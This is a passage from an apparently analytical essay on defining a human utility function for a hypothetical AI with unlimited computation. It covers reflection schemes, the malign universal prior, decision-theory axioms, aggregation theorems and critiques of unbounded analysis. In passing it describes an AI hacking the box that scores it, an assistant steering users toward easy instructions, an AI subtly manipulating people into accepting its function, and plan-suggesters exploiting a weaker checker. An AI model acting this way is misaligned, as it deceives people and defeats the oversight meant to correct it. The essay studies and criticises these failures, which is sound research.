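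As a further safeguard, a designer with a hypercomputer can run the reflection to the end, have it return a complete utility function, and only then start an AI that maximises this function. Nothing the AI does can then change the function. The people in the simulation could still give in to an AI they had only predicted, for example one that refuses to do anything unless every outcome scores 1. But an AI that maximises whatever function it receives has no motive to make such a threat. The single-number version lacks this protection because its AI has a goal before anyone in the simulation has decided what to reward.

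### Manipulators inside the universal prior

Step 2 of Christiano's definition uses the universal prior to turn a finite set of brain data into a person. Christiano himself raised the best-known objection to relying on the prior, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops it with further arguments and examples. The prior includes every program, even those that simulate entire universes. Some short ones may produce intelligent beings. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make an important decision, and try to influence that decision.

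To do this, they would choose an easily described place in their own universe and copy the other party's data there. "Simulate this universe and read what is written in that place" is a fairly short program, so the prior gives it some weight. The beings would copy the data correctly up to the important prediction and then write whatever suited them.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. An honest program that explains the brain data needs 1,000 bits for our laws of physics and 400 bits to locate the scanner, for a total of 1,400. The manipulators' program needs 1,050 bits for the laws of their universe, 50 bits for the place where they write, and 200 bits to specify which user of the prior they are targeting, for a total of 1,300. Their program then has 2^100 times as much weight as the honest one. If specifying the target took 450 bits instead, the honest program would have 2^150 times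 as much weight as theirs. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

The limit on Solomonoff induction's errors doesn't help here, because it depends on new data continuing to arrive. The brain data end before the reflection begins, so no observation tests the prediction of what H would do in a thousand simulated years. Manipulators who have copied the data correctly so far could therefore dictate the whole utility function.

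A sceptic in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* thinks the objection needs an unexplained gap in computing power, because the manipulators must understand the universal prior well enough to control its predictions while using much less computation than using the prior takes. A related criticism is that if people can only approximate the prior, programs inside their approximation might contain coarser approximations, which might contain coarser ones still, and the manipulators would have to predict the result of the whole series. The reply was that such gaps in computing power are very common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency. For example, we know without running it that a program that tried every divisor would conclude that 2^100 is not prime.

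The reply seems stronger in this thought experiment than in practice, because a real computer would have to leave out programs that simulate universes in detail, while an unlimited machine runs them all. But the reply is still only an argument that manipulation is possible, and it includes no estimate of how much weight the manipulators would have. That uncertainty might be tolerable for most uses of the prior. A designer who intends to optimise the whole future according to one untested prediction needs a proof that the weight is small, and no one has such a proof.

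QACI has some defences: it gives less weight to slow programs, and it prefers matching files that are close in time, so that attackers can't easily capture the search with their own files. According to the civilisation proposal, QACI is still open to manipulators in the prior and to unfriendly AIs that someone in the altered present-day world might launch. Another suggestion is for the AI to ignore every hypothesis in which it is inside a simulation. This wouldn't repair the definition of H, because a hypothesis can describe the AI's surroundings correctly and still be wrong about the person.

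### What would isolation do to a person?

Even a perfect copy of a person might not deliberate well. One reader of Christiano's proposal imagined being kidnapped and kept in a box for the rest of his life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. He might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Removing the parts of the brain that cause boredom and resentment isn't safe, because nobody knows what else those parts do.

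Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and could start by creating very pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. The members could be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. This deals with the loneliness, but one person would have to get a great deal right at the beginning. H would have to design a society, keep it productive and stop everyone's values, including H's own, from drifting. Another reader thought this far too hard for one person.

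In comfortable surroundings, H might create an attractive companion, then more and more pleasures, and put off the task forever. Early choices about the surroundings could also greatly affect the final answer. Christiano acknowledged that H's values might change in other ways. H would soon realise that the situation must be hypothetical, because the computer appears to be infinite, and might then think differently about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

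H might also decide that selfishness is correct, or discover that much of what people value is selfish. The AI could then have a utility function that favors the simulated people instead of the ones outside. The fixed human utility function in version B doesn't prevent this if part of it refers to "me", since that word would mean one person for the copy and another for the original.

The designer could reduce these risks by starting with a community, as the civilisation proposal does, or by using short intervals, as QACI does. The designer could also run the reflection many times with different surroundings and random events. If everyone shares one utility function, every successful run should produce it, so different outputs would prove that at least one run had failed. Matching outputs would be some evidence of success, but all the runs could still have failed in the same way.

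### Would the simulated people matter morally?

A simulation accurate enough to reproduce someone's moral reasoning may also reproduce their capacity to suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that AI developers should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Emulated people are a clear case where these aims can conflict, because the designer would be using them to make another AI safe.

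The problem is largest in the civilisation proposal. It could create billions of people, who would suffer whatever illness and violence their history contains, and it ends their world when the answer arrives or the check fails. The author suggests that the civilisation could send brain scans with its answer so that its people can join ours. This might save some of those alive at the end, but not those who had already died.

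In principle, Christiano's version doesn't need to simulate anyone. An AI might prove facts about what H would conclude without creating H, just as a mathematician can prove things about a program without running it. Yudkowsky similarly hoped that an AI could extrapolate humanity's volition without creating new people. The AI might, for example, be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposal. He also thought that forbidding sentient simulations might bias the extrapolation or prevent it from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are sentient.

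Unlimited computation makes this problem worse because it removes the need for shortcuts, and the obvious way to use a hypercomputer is to run everything. If computing the universal prior means running every program, the machine will run every simulated person that any program describes, including those in terrible worlds, before H has answered any questions. People disagree about whether running a program is enough to create someone who can suffer. The designer has to take some position on this before using the machine and can't wait for the simulated people to settle it.

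H would face the same question inside T. A reader argued that a decent person wouldn't search through simulated Earths for colleagues if many of those Earths would be full of misery. If that is right, choosing a kind person as H would rule out one of the ways Christiano expected H to find help.

### Choosing the person and the conditions

The definition doesn't list any values, but the designer's own values can enter through its details. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, so the designer might leave hunger out of the simulation. But people may care about others who are hungry partly because they can feel hunger themselves. The designer also has to decide how long to run the simulation, and according to the essay, people have much weaker intuitions about this than about right and wrong.

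The choice of person matters even more obviously. Readers of Christiano's proposal asked what would happen if H were not clever enough for the task, or if H were Hitler. Yudkowsky answered this kind of worry by including everyone alive, but he accepted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He thought programmers might fairly try up to three starting points if the first ones failed. Choosing among three would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

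In version B, the choice of person should matter less, because everyone has the same utility function. If Hitler shared it, he didn't know it or act on it, and a long enough reflection would have to correct him. That is a lot to require of reflection, so the designer still has good reason to pick someone wiser.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the hopeful possibility that almost anyone who thinks for long enough will find the right function, in which case the details of the simulation matter little. It argues that this is too uncertain to bet the future on, and warns that if the reflection stops at the wrong function, the result will be a proxy for an AI to exploit. This is a fair objection to treating the proposal as neutral, but a weaker objection to using it, because a rough choice of conditions might lead to the right answer even though a rough list of values would not.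 H can notice that hunger is missing from the simulation and allow for it, whereas a written utility function can't correct its own omissions.

### How could the designer tell that it had worked?

The proposal would succeed completely if the reflection returned the human utility function, or one close enough that an exhaustive search for the best plan would be safe. Nobody could check this directly without already having the true function. Christiano's "not terrible" bar is far lower. It requires only that people see no obvious disaster in advance, but an unlimited search can find disasters that aren't obvious.

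Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This could stop an AI that was about to fill the solar system with smiley faces. But the judge could also reject a good future because it was shocking. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled at interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition had been a mistake. A judge could also approve a future that only looks good, known as a siren world.

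One critic argues that the output can't define human values, because we can already describe ways the reflection might go wrong. The critic is right about what the word "values" means, since people's values wouldn't change if H went mad and demanded paperclips. But the designer only needs a procedure that returns the right function, not a definition in that sense. The critic's point is that people outside the simulation have to give a separate argument that the procedure is reliable.

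Several steps also lack the formal definitions that a program would need:

- **Finding the person.** Christiano's version searches for programs that fit the brain data, but has no test for whether the winning program is the person. QACI only sketches its model of physics, and Leake and Persson assume that a slow enough signature function exists without constructing one.
- **Changing the question.** QACI defines an altered world through its pairs of programs. Nobody has proved that the pairs with the most weight describe what would really have happened if the file had been different.
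- **Reflecting well.** Each proposal describes a setting in which good reflection might happen. None gives a condition that separates good reflection from madness, manipulation or endless distraction.
- **Combining the answers.** Leake and Persson are undecided between averaging the scoring functions and a bargaining rule that would make it harder for some of them to threaten others.
- **Acting on the result.** Leake and Persson simply posit an AI that looks for high-scoring actions. For an AI with a utility function over worlds, Arbital points out that someone must also say what it means for a world to follow from an action, and proposes leaving that question to the AI as well.

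## Is there a human utility function to specify?

Writing down the human utility function, inferring it from behaviour and defining it through reflection all assume that it exists, but people may not have one. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them, so we can compare those conditions with how people choose.

### What the theorem guarantees

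John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles, which give each possible outcome some probability. (A certain outcome counts as a gamble too.) The preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the person likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they like C at least as much as A.
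- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place. As Demski puts it, making that substitution can't make a gamble worth less.

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to build one. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If you are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. You could also set the ends of the scale at 1 and 5, which would put Bangkok at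 4. Both functions describe the same preferences, because only the relative distances between utilities matter.

In a trivial sense, everyone has a utility function, whatever their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an agent that does nothing maximises some function, such as one that rewards doing nothing. But the designer needs a function that captures what people care about, and four things could prevent it from existing.

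### Inconsistent preferences

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that lead many people to break the independence axiom. Each column of the table shows what the person receives with the probability at the top.

| | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, safe | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
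| Second choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Within each choice, the 89% column is the same for both options, so it shouldn't affect the decision. The other two columns are the same in both choices. Independence therefore requires people to play safe both times or take the risk both times, but as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* notes, many people don't. A common pattern is to take the certain million in the first choice and the risk in the second. If *u* is the person's utility function, the first decision implies

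0.11 *u*($1 million) > 0.10 *u*($5 million) + 0.01 *u*(nothing)

and the second implies the exact opposite. No utility function over these amounts of money can produce both decisions.

One defence is that the table leaves out how people feel about an outcome. Someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than someone who probably would have got nothing anyway. If we count these as two different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. But if every difference in circumstances counted as a new outcome, no pattern of choices could break the axioms. The designer would need a rule for which differences matter, and that rule would be partly a judgment about values.

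People's preferences can also violate transitivity. Suppose a buyer prefers car B to car A because it is faster, car C to car B because it is safer, and car A to car C because it is more beautiful. The usual argument against such preferences is the money pump. If the buyer owns A, they will trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves them with their original car and less money. A dealer could repeat this until the buyer had no money left.

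The money pump is a good reason to want consistent preferences, but it doesn't determine which consistent preferences the designer should give the AI. Reversing any one of the three comparisons removes the cycle and protects the buyer equally well from the dealer, but the best car depends on which one is reversed. Reversing the preference for B over A makes A the best car, reversing C over B makes B the best, and reversing A over C makes C the best.

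### Incomplete preferences

Sometimes people have no preference between two options and aren't indifferent either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If this person were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 for staying would make them prefer to stay. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that they haven't worked out how to compare freedom with security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments which found that people have incomplete preferences.

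There is a money-pump argument for completeness too. Suppose our potential emigrant plans to stay and has the extra $100. They have no preference between staying and leaving, so they may trade that plan for a place in the other country. They may then trade the place for a chance to stay without the $100, which is clearly worse than what they started with. But they can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this reply to Thornley and say that Petersen has turned it into a formal rule for making choices.

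Many decision theorists don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most require only that a person could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules. A designer could then give the AI a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable way of filling them in, and have it prefer one plan to another only when the first has higher utility under every function.

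Suppose staying scores 10 for freedom and 2 for security, leaving scores 2 and 10, and any weight on freedom from 30% to 70% is acceptable, with the rest on security. At 70%, staying beats leaving by 7.6 to 4.4. At 30%, leaving wins by the same margin. The AI therefore has no preference between them. But it would prefer a third plan that scored 9 for both, because that plan would score 9 at every acceptable weight. Incomplete preferences needn't stop a powerful AI from acting, since it may find plans that avoid the hard choice. When no such plan exists, the AI could leave the decision to the person. An AI that needed a complete ranking might instead push people towards an option they had not yet decided they wanted.

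Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that gaps in an AI's preferences could even make it safer. An assistant that is rewarded for following its current instructions, and tries to maximize its total reward over its whole life, has a reason to persuade people to give it easy instructions. The proposed remedy is to give the assistant complete preferences between histories with the same sequence of instructions, and no preference between histories with different ones. It would then try to do each task well without caring which tasks it received. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this into an AI at scale.

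### Preferences that change

Some preferences change because a person learns facts, as when Fred finds out which box holds the diamond. Coherent extrapolated volition already allows for these changes.

Other changes in preference don't come from learning facts. People can deliberately practise an art form until they appreciate it more, or gradually lower their hopes to fit oppressive conditions. In such cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the designer has to decide which to satisfy. An AI that serves only present preferences may change them in undesirable ways. If it averages over a person's whole life, it needs a way to weigh their wishes at twenty against their wishes at sixty.

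A fixed utility function can allow for people changing, because it can score whole histories and could give a high score to one in which people learn, mature and change their minds. The designer would still have to say which changes are good, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. A rule against all outside influence would be too strict because it would forbid teaching.

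### Disagreement between people

Even if every person had a fixed utility function, the designer would have to combine billions of them. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, there is only one way to do this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state the conditions in terms of AI. Every person and the AI must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and they must all have the same beliefs. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the AI must prefer *x* to *y* too. The AI's utility function then has to be a weighted sum:

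U(*x*) = *w*₁U₁(*x*) + *w*₂U₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*x*)

The theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose one of three plans together.

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Sum with Ann's utility tripled | 3 | 2.4 | 1 |

With equal weights, the compromise plan Y wins. But if all of Ann's utilities are tripled, X wins, even though the new numbers describe the same preferences, just as Bangkok's utility could be 3/4 or 4. Ann's and Bob's choices can't show which scale is right, because Ann would choose X whether she loved it or only found it the least bad option.

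Harsanyi argued for weighting everyone's utility equally, because someone who had an equal chance of becoming each person, and didn't mind risk, would want to maximise average utility. This works only if the utilities are already on a common scale. The designer could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but that would treat someone who finds every outcome mildly pleasant as though they had as much at stake as someone facing torture.

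The designer might try to avoid comparing utilities by using only the order in which people rank the options. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows what this costs. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two
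- no single person's preferences always decide the result

Majority voting can give a group cyclic preferences even when each voter's preferences are consistent. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the same kind of cycle as the car buyer's.

The result also depends on which preferences the designer combines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy an AI that could produce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but their answers wouldn't measure whether the arrangement was fair to the writers. *Combining individual preference utility functions* raises the related problem that many people have preferences about what others do, such as wanting them to adopt a particular religion. A simple sum would count both a missionary's wish to convert a neighbour and the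 neighbour's wish to be left alone.

### Constructing a function

People who use the simplified problem can accept all this, because they assume a fixed utility function to study other difficulties. Armstrong, more boldly, thinks we can construct a good enough utility function from people's preferences, though he agrees that they are contradictory, incomplete and easy to manipulate. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference and people supply the right assumptions.

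He starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mind while holding most things constant. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is one. Because these comparisons are part of a person's thinking, they contain information that behaviour alone doesn't, which is how Armstrong gets around his own theorem with Mindermann. The construction has roughly these steps:

1. Choose a person and a short period of time, and find the partial preferences the person has then. To find more, consider how they would answer brief hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change their mind.
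2. Give each preference a weight based on how strongly the person holds it, with less weight for preferences about situations far outside normal experience.
3. Group similar preferences and extend each group to cover all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
4. Use the person's preferences about their own preferences to adjust the weights.
5. Put everything on a common scale and add it up.

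Suppose the dieter who always takes the cake has a love of cake with a weight of 5 and a wish to be healthy with a weight of 3. His wish that food tempted him less halves the weight on cake to 2.5, so the finished function ranks salad above cake. Armstrong also expects weighted sums to produce sensible compromises between conflicting desires. In his example, a person with both altruistic and murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games.

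Armstrong chose a utility function as the end product because he thinks it is more likely than other kinds of preferences to stay the same when an agent can modify itself. He claims that an AI with unlimited computing power, a perfect model of the person's brain and knowledge of the universe could construct the function exactly if someone made all the definitions rigorous, which is most of the difficulty. One reader asked how the method would extend a preference for pleasant conscious experiences to every possible world when nobody can tell which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong replied that this was part of the problem of connecting the symbols in a person's mind to the world, and agreed that existing machine learning couldn't solve it.

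*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine those preferences. Armstrong expects many details of the method to be arbitrary and hopes that every reasonable version will avoid disaster. That hope may be justified for an AI that stays close to ordinary life, but an exhaustive search will include the strangest possible futures, where people's preferences have the least weight and the method of extending them matters most. Armstrong suggests a small penalty for ambiguous extreme situations, which may not be enough if a faulty extension gives one of those situations an enormous score.

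People might also reject the result because a machine had told them what they wanted. Armstrong suggests involving the person in constructing the function, and also considers letting the AI subtly manipulate people into accepting one that seems safe. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less, which seems right. Manipulating people into agreement would also remove one of the few ways to find out that the function is wrong.

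### The case against using a utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the goal of specifying a human utility function. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, so preferences aren't the basic material of human values. In their model of a decision, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then acts. A utility function represents only the result, not the reasons, so an AI may be unable to extend it to a new situation in a way the person would endorse. Expected utility theory also provides no way to judge whether a preference is acceptable.

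They also object that many utility functions are too hard to maximise, and that no central planner could compute the best plan for humanity. These objections don't apply in the thought experiment, because a hypercomputer could do both. More computing power would not answer their objections about reasons, incomplete preferences and changing values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead give each AI system standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. It would be uncertain about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, allow the user's values to develop, and refuse to harm others. This is a more believable description of good behaviour than maximising a sum, and people who disagree about the best future might still agree on it. But the designer would still have to define harm, manipulation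 and respect for autonomy precisely enough for a program to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training AI systems on human judgments about good assistance, which would bring back the problem of situations that none of the examples cover.

A more radical view is that no finite specification could ever be final. *alignment is infinite*, one of a series of online notes, argues that a mind that keeps getting smarter will keep meeting new ways of thinking, and will have to think afresh about whether and how to adopt each one. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have identified the internet as something to prepare for, let alone understood it well enough to manage it. The note allows that some narrower problems are finite, and that some beings could stop thinking. For example, a being that only wanted most of the galaxy's planets turned into diamond could stop once it had launched machines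 to do the job. By this argument, the diamond problem in version A could have a final answer even if the problem of human values doesn't.

This is a strong argument against a finished list of values, but a weaker one against a finite program that continues to learn, since a short program can keep producing new results forever. The note replies that the program's thinking would have to keep developing, and that expecting a fixed method for this is like expecting one for all of mathematics. But finite human genomes have produced people who keep inventing new mathematics. The argument does show that the designer can't check how such a program would respond to ideas nobody has had yet.

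### Easier, or a different problem?

Even if people have no single utility function, version B is easier than the real problem, or at least no harder. A program that acts well for real people has to handle preferences that are cyclic or incomplete, that change over time, and that conflict with other people's. People who all share one fixed and complete set of preferences are a special case without these problems, and it is hard to see why the program would fail them. So if nobody can write a friendly program for these simpler people, nobody can write one for real people either.

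A solution to version B might not work for real people, however. Suppose it searches for the one true utility function, and the designer runs it on the car buyer. No function fits, so the program will either fail or return one that makes A, B or C the best car, depending on some detail of its code. This hardly matters with cars, but if the same thing happened with freedom and security, that detail could decide the future of humanity. To prevent this, the designer would need rules for repairing cycles, leaving gaps, judging changes and weighing people against one another. Finding the utility function of someone who has one gives no practice in writing those rules.

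The usual approach to version B may also make it look harder than it is. The goal is a friendly AI, and most attempts try to specify a function that is safe to maximise by exhaustive search. An assistant that did a limited amount of good and left most decisions to people might need a much less exact specification, and it would count as a friendly AI if it was capable enough. Its designer would still have to state its limits precisely, and nobody has done that for an AI with unlimited computing power.

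## Is unlimited computation a fair simplification?

Assuming unlimited computation is easier to defend than assuming a single human utility function, but critics have argued that it leads to paradoxes, draws researchers towards the wrong problems and allows solutions that nobody could use.

### The relaxation argument

John Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, gives a standard defence of this simplification. He argues that the hard parts of a problem largely determine its solution, so it helps to identify them early. Someone planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles thinks about the route and ignores petrol stations, which are everywhere. With an electric car, the driver would need to consider charging stations from the start. Computing power and data are both growing quickly, so Wentworth counts any problem that more of them would solve as easy. That includes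 prediction, since Solomonoff induction already shows how to get the best predictions from a given set of data.

This strategy is called problem relaxation. The researcher removes a constraint, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide work on the original. It relies on a simple relation between two sets of programs:

solutions within real limits ⊆ solutions with the limits removed

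Any program that can run on an ordinary computer can also run on a hypercomputer, so building a friendly AI can't be harder with unlimited computation than without it.

The relation holds only because the designer doesn't have to use the extra computation. A program that is safe on a slow machine might be disastrous on a hypercomputer. It still solves the relaxed problem, because the designer can limit it to the number of steps a real computer would run.

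| Finding about the unlimited machine | What follows for a real machine |
|---|---|
| Someone has a solution | A practical version may exist, but finding it could take decades, as it did with chess |
| Someone proves that there is no solution | There is no solution |
| Nobody knows of a solution | Nobody knows of one for a real machine either, and faster hardware alone won't provide it |
| One particular algorithm fails | Nothing, unless the alternatives fail too |

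After a reader mentioned the malign universal prior, Wentworth stressed that a single failure is of limited value. The designer can use Solomonoff induction but doesn't have to, and if leaving it out gets rid of the manipulators, they are an easy problem on any machine. Inferring goals from behaviour is a better candidate for a hard problem. The easy goal inference problem allows unlimited data as well as unlimited computation, and the theorem about planners covers every reward function, whichever algorithm proposes it.

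Another reader, Donald Hobson, thought the main reason to assume infinite computation was to show which parts of a problem people can solve without solving the rest. He also expected most good finite algorithms to approach some simple ideal as their resources grow, and thought the ideal was often easier to find first. For example, brute-force search is simpler than backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust a neural network during training. This is a claim about how people discover algorithms, so the relation between the two sets can't establish it.

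### Can impossible machines lead to paradoxes?

One reader of MIRI's essay on its approach warned that theorists who give agents unlimited computing steps will mostly prove paradoxes, because two such agents can't reason about each other.

A coin game shows the difficulty. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If neither can simulate the other, both show heads. With one level of simulation, each works out what the other would do with none and picks the best reply. With two levels, each replies to what the other would do with one, and so on.

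| Levels of simulation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Heads |
| Bob | Heads | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads |

The pattern repeats every four levels and never settles, so this method can't determine what Ann and Bob would do with unlimited computation.

The usual defence limits theorists to operations that larger and larger finite machines can approximate. That rule correctly excludes Ann and Bob's method, so a theorist must find another, such as letting both players choose at random. The critic similarly recommended following the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes, who started from finite quantities and treated an infinite case as the limit of finite ones. The two sides therefore mostly agree, and the objection restricts how theorists may use infinity but doesn't give them a reason to avoid it.

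### Failures that depend on scale

John Maxwell, the reader who mentioned the malign prior, pointed out that some failures never occur with existing algorithms and appear only as data and computation grow towards infinity. He thought the key question was whether every algorithm would fail this way at a large enough scale, or only the one under discussion.

MIRI's essay describes a program that breaks open the box that scores its answers and makes the box report the top score forever. A weak program would never find this plan, but any sufficiently powerful search for a high score could, so this kind of failure is general. The malign prior, by contrast, may be a problem for only one method of prediction.

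Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asks what happens to a proposal when the AI's abilities change, and distinguishes three requirements:

- **Robustness to scaling up.** The design shouldn't depend on the AI being too weak to do harm. A designer might add restrictions so that the easiest way to reach a goal has a welcome side effect, but a cleverer AI could find a way around them.
- **Robustness to scaling down.** The design shouldn't depend on the AI being extremely capable, or should at least fail gracefully if it isn't. An AI that acts only on the approval of perfectly predicted humans may behave well, while one that predicts them badly may pursue an almost random goal.
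- **Robustness to relative scale.** The design shouldn't depend on its parts being equally powerful. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, a much stronger suggester will find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

The second requirement is a serious problem for several of the proposals about simulated people. If a design relies on a chain of 1,000 predicted human judgments, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole chain is free of errors only about 37% of the time. A designer working with an unlimited machine and enough data might never notice this weakness.

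The commenter Adam Shimi summarised the first two requirements as checks on whether a proposal breaks at the limit of optimality and whether it works only there. An unbounded solution has to work at the limit, so the thought experiment tests for the first weakness but hides the second. Conjecture's *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought* says its author didn't see the value of the second test until recently. Version C includes this test because the finished AI has to run on an ordinary computer.

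Garrabrant doesn't insist that every design pass all three. People may have to rely on a design that fails at least one, but they should then know that it does and avoid pushing it too far.

### Do limits make minds what they are?

Jacob Cannell, replying to MIRI's essay in 2015, suggested that more computing power could make the problem harder. A very powerful AI would predict the world far into the future, where there are vastly more possibilities, and nobody could define a sensible utility function over a model that large. He proposed starting with a small model of the world and extending the model and the values together, as children do.

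Nate Soares, who wrote the essay, answered that a designer with too much computing power "can always just... not use it". This follows from the relaxation argument, but Cannell replied that he meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. To simulate an infinite universe for a video game, a programmer needs a method for which the computation required depends on what the player sees, not the size of the universe, and thinking about an infinitely fast computer wouldn't help the programmer find one.

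Kaj Sotala, another reader, accepted that the extra power can't make the problem literally harder, but thought it might draw attention to the wrong solutions. His example was ontology identification. AIXI can replace every description of the world with one in terms of the smallest particles, so theorists ask what happens to its goal when carbon atoms disappear from the model. A mind with limited resources would keep several models, use the detailed ones only when the added precision was worth the extra computation, and build them to serve goals it had already defined at a higher level. The designer would then have to ensure that the right arrangement of particles in the detailed model always corresponded to "carbon" in the simpler one.

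Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this anyway, because any general AI would need it. That seems too optimistic about safety. An AI could connect its concepts perfectly and still have a goal that refers to the wrong one. But he is right that the two descriptions of the problem suggest different research, and the relaxation argument gives no reason to prefer the first.

Soares and Cannell also disagreed about whether tidy theories help. Soares cited the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of logical statements using many improvised rules. He argued that their builders could have concluded that the world was too messy for anything better, but Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which show how uncertain facts depend on one another and which replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell replied that this happened in only a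 few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems elsewhere. Developments since then have supported Cannell's view of how people build capable AI, but they haven't settled whether people can make such systems safe without the theory that Soares thought was missing.

The critic who warned of paradoxes described a proof that a design becomes less certain of its values as its resources grow, and acts more cautiously until it receives more training. The proof would also show how quickly this happens. Only a theory of limited minds could provide this guarantee, because it can't be stated in a theory that begins with infinite resources.

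Even in version B, the designer still needs to understand how limited computation shapes human behaviour, because the people whose values the designer wants to specify are limited reasoners. Kosoy's method for reading goals from a program needed an account of such reasoners even on an unlimited machine.

### Solutions that nobody could use

Another worry is that the relaxed problem may be too easy. In a discussion under *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (Christiano, 2019), Wei Dai suggested aiming first for an aligned AI that could be far less efficient than an unaligned one. If researchers couldn't build even that, they would have fairly strong evidence that an efficient aligned AI was impossible or too hard for them to build. Christiano asked whether "imitate a human, but run it fast" would count as a solution. Dai guessed that it wouldn't, because the imitation might have selfish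 goals.

An unlimited computer can run an imitation at any speed, so a fast imitation is an obvious thing to try. Nobody has shown that it would be safe, and the elaborate versions with simulated researchers have many gaps. Filling those gaps would solve version B, but it might not help developers with real computers.

*Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky's article on the method, describes this danger. One of its examples is an AI that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computation, the AI could simulate the successor exactly, but it would have to be larger than the successor, so the solution doesn't show how an AI could safely build something more capable than itself. The unrealistic assumption has removed the part of the problem that people wanted to understand. According to the article, one warning sign is that a paper using the method was too easy to write.

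Yudkowsky proposes stating exactly what is wrong with such a solution and adding a requirement that rules it out. In this case, the AI must approve of its successor through general reasoning, without knowing each of its future actions. A theorist could then allow the AI to search through all possible logical proofs. This is still wildly unrealistic, but nobody knew how to solve the problem even with that ability, so the problem exposed a gap in understanding.

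A theorist can also hide the difficulty in a symbol, like the chess programmer's "ideal goodness". The article's example is an agent whose formula includes an undefined term for everything that changes or destroys its own hardware. Running the code would reveal the omission, but theorists can't run code written for a hypercomputer, so they lose one of the main ways programmers find mistakes. Cannell wanted to keep the ability to test by running a population of childlike AIs and spreading the safest designs as the population grew more intelligent. This would work only if good behaviour in weak AIs predicted good behaviour in strong ones.

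### Christiano's middle course

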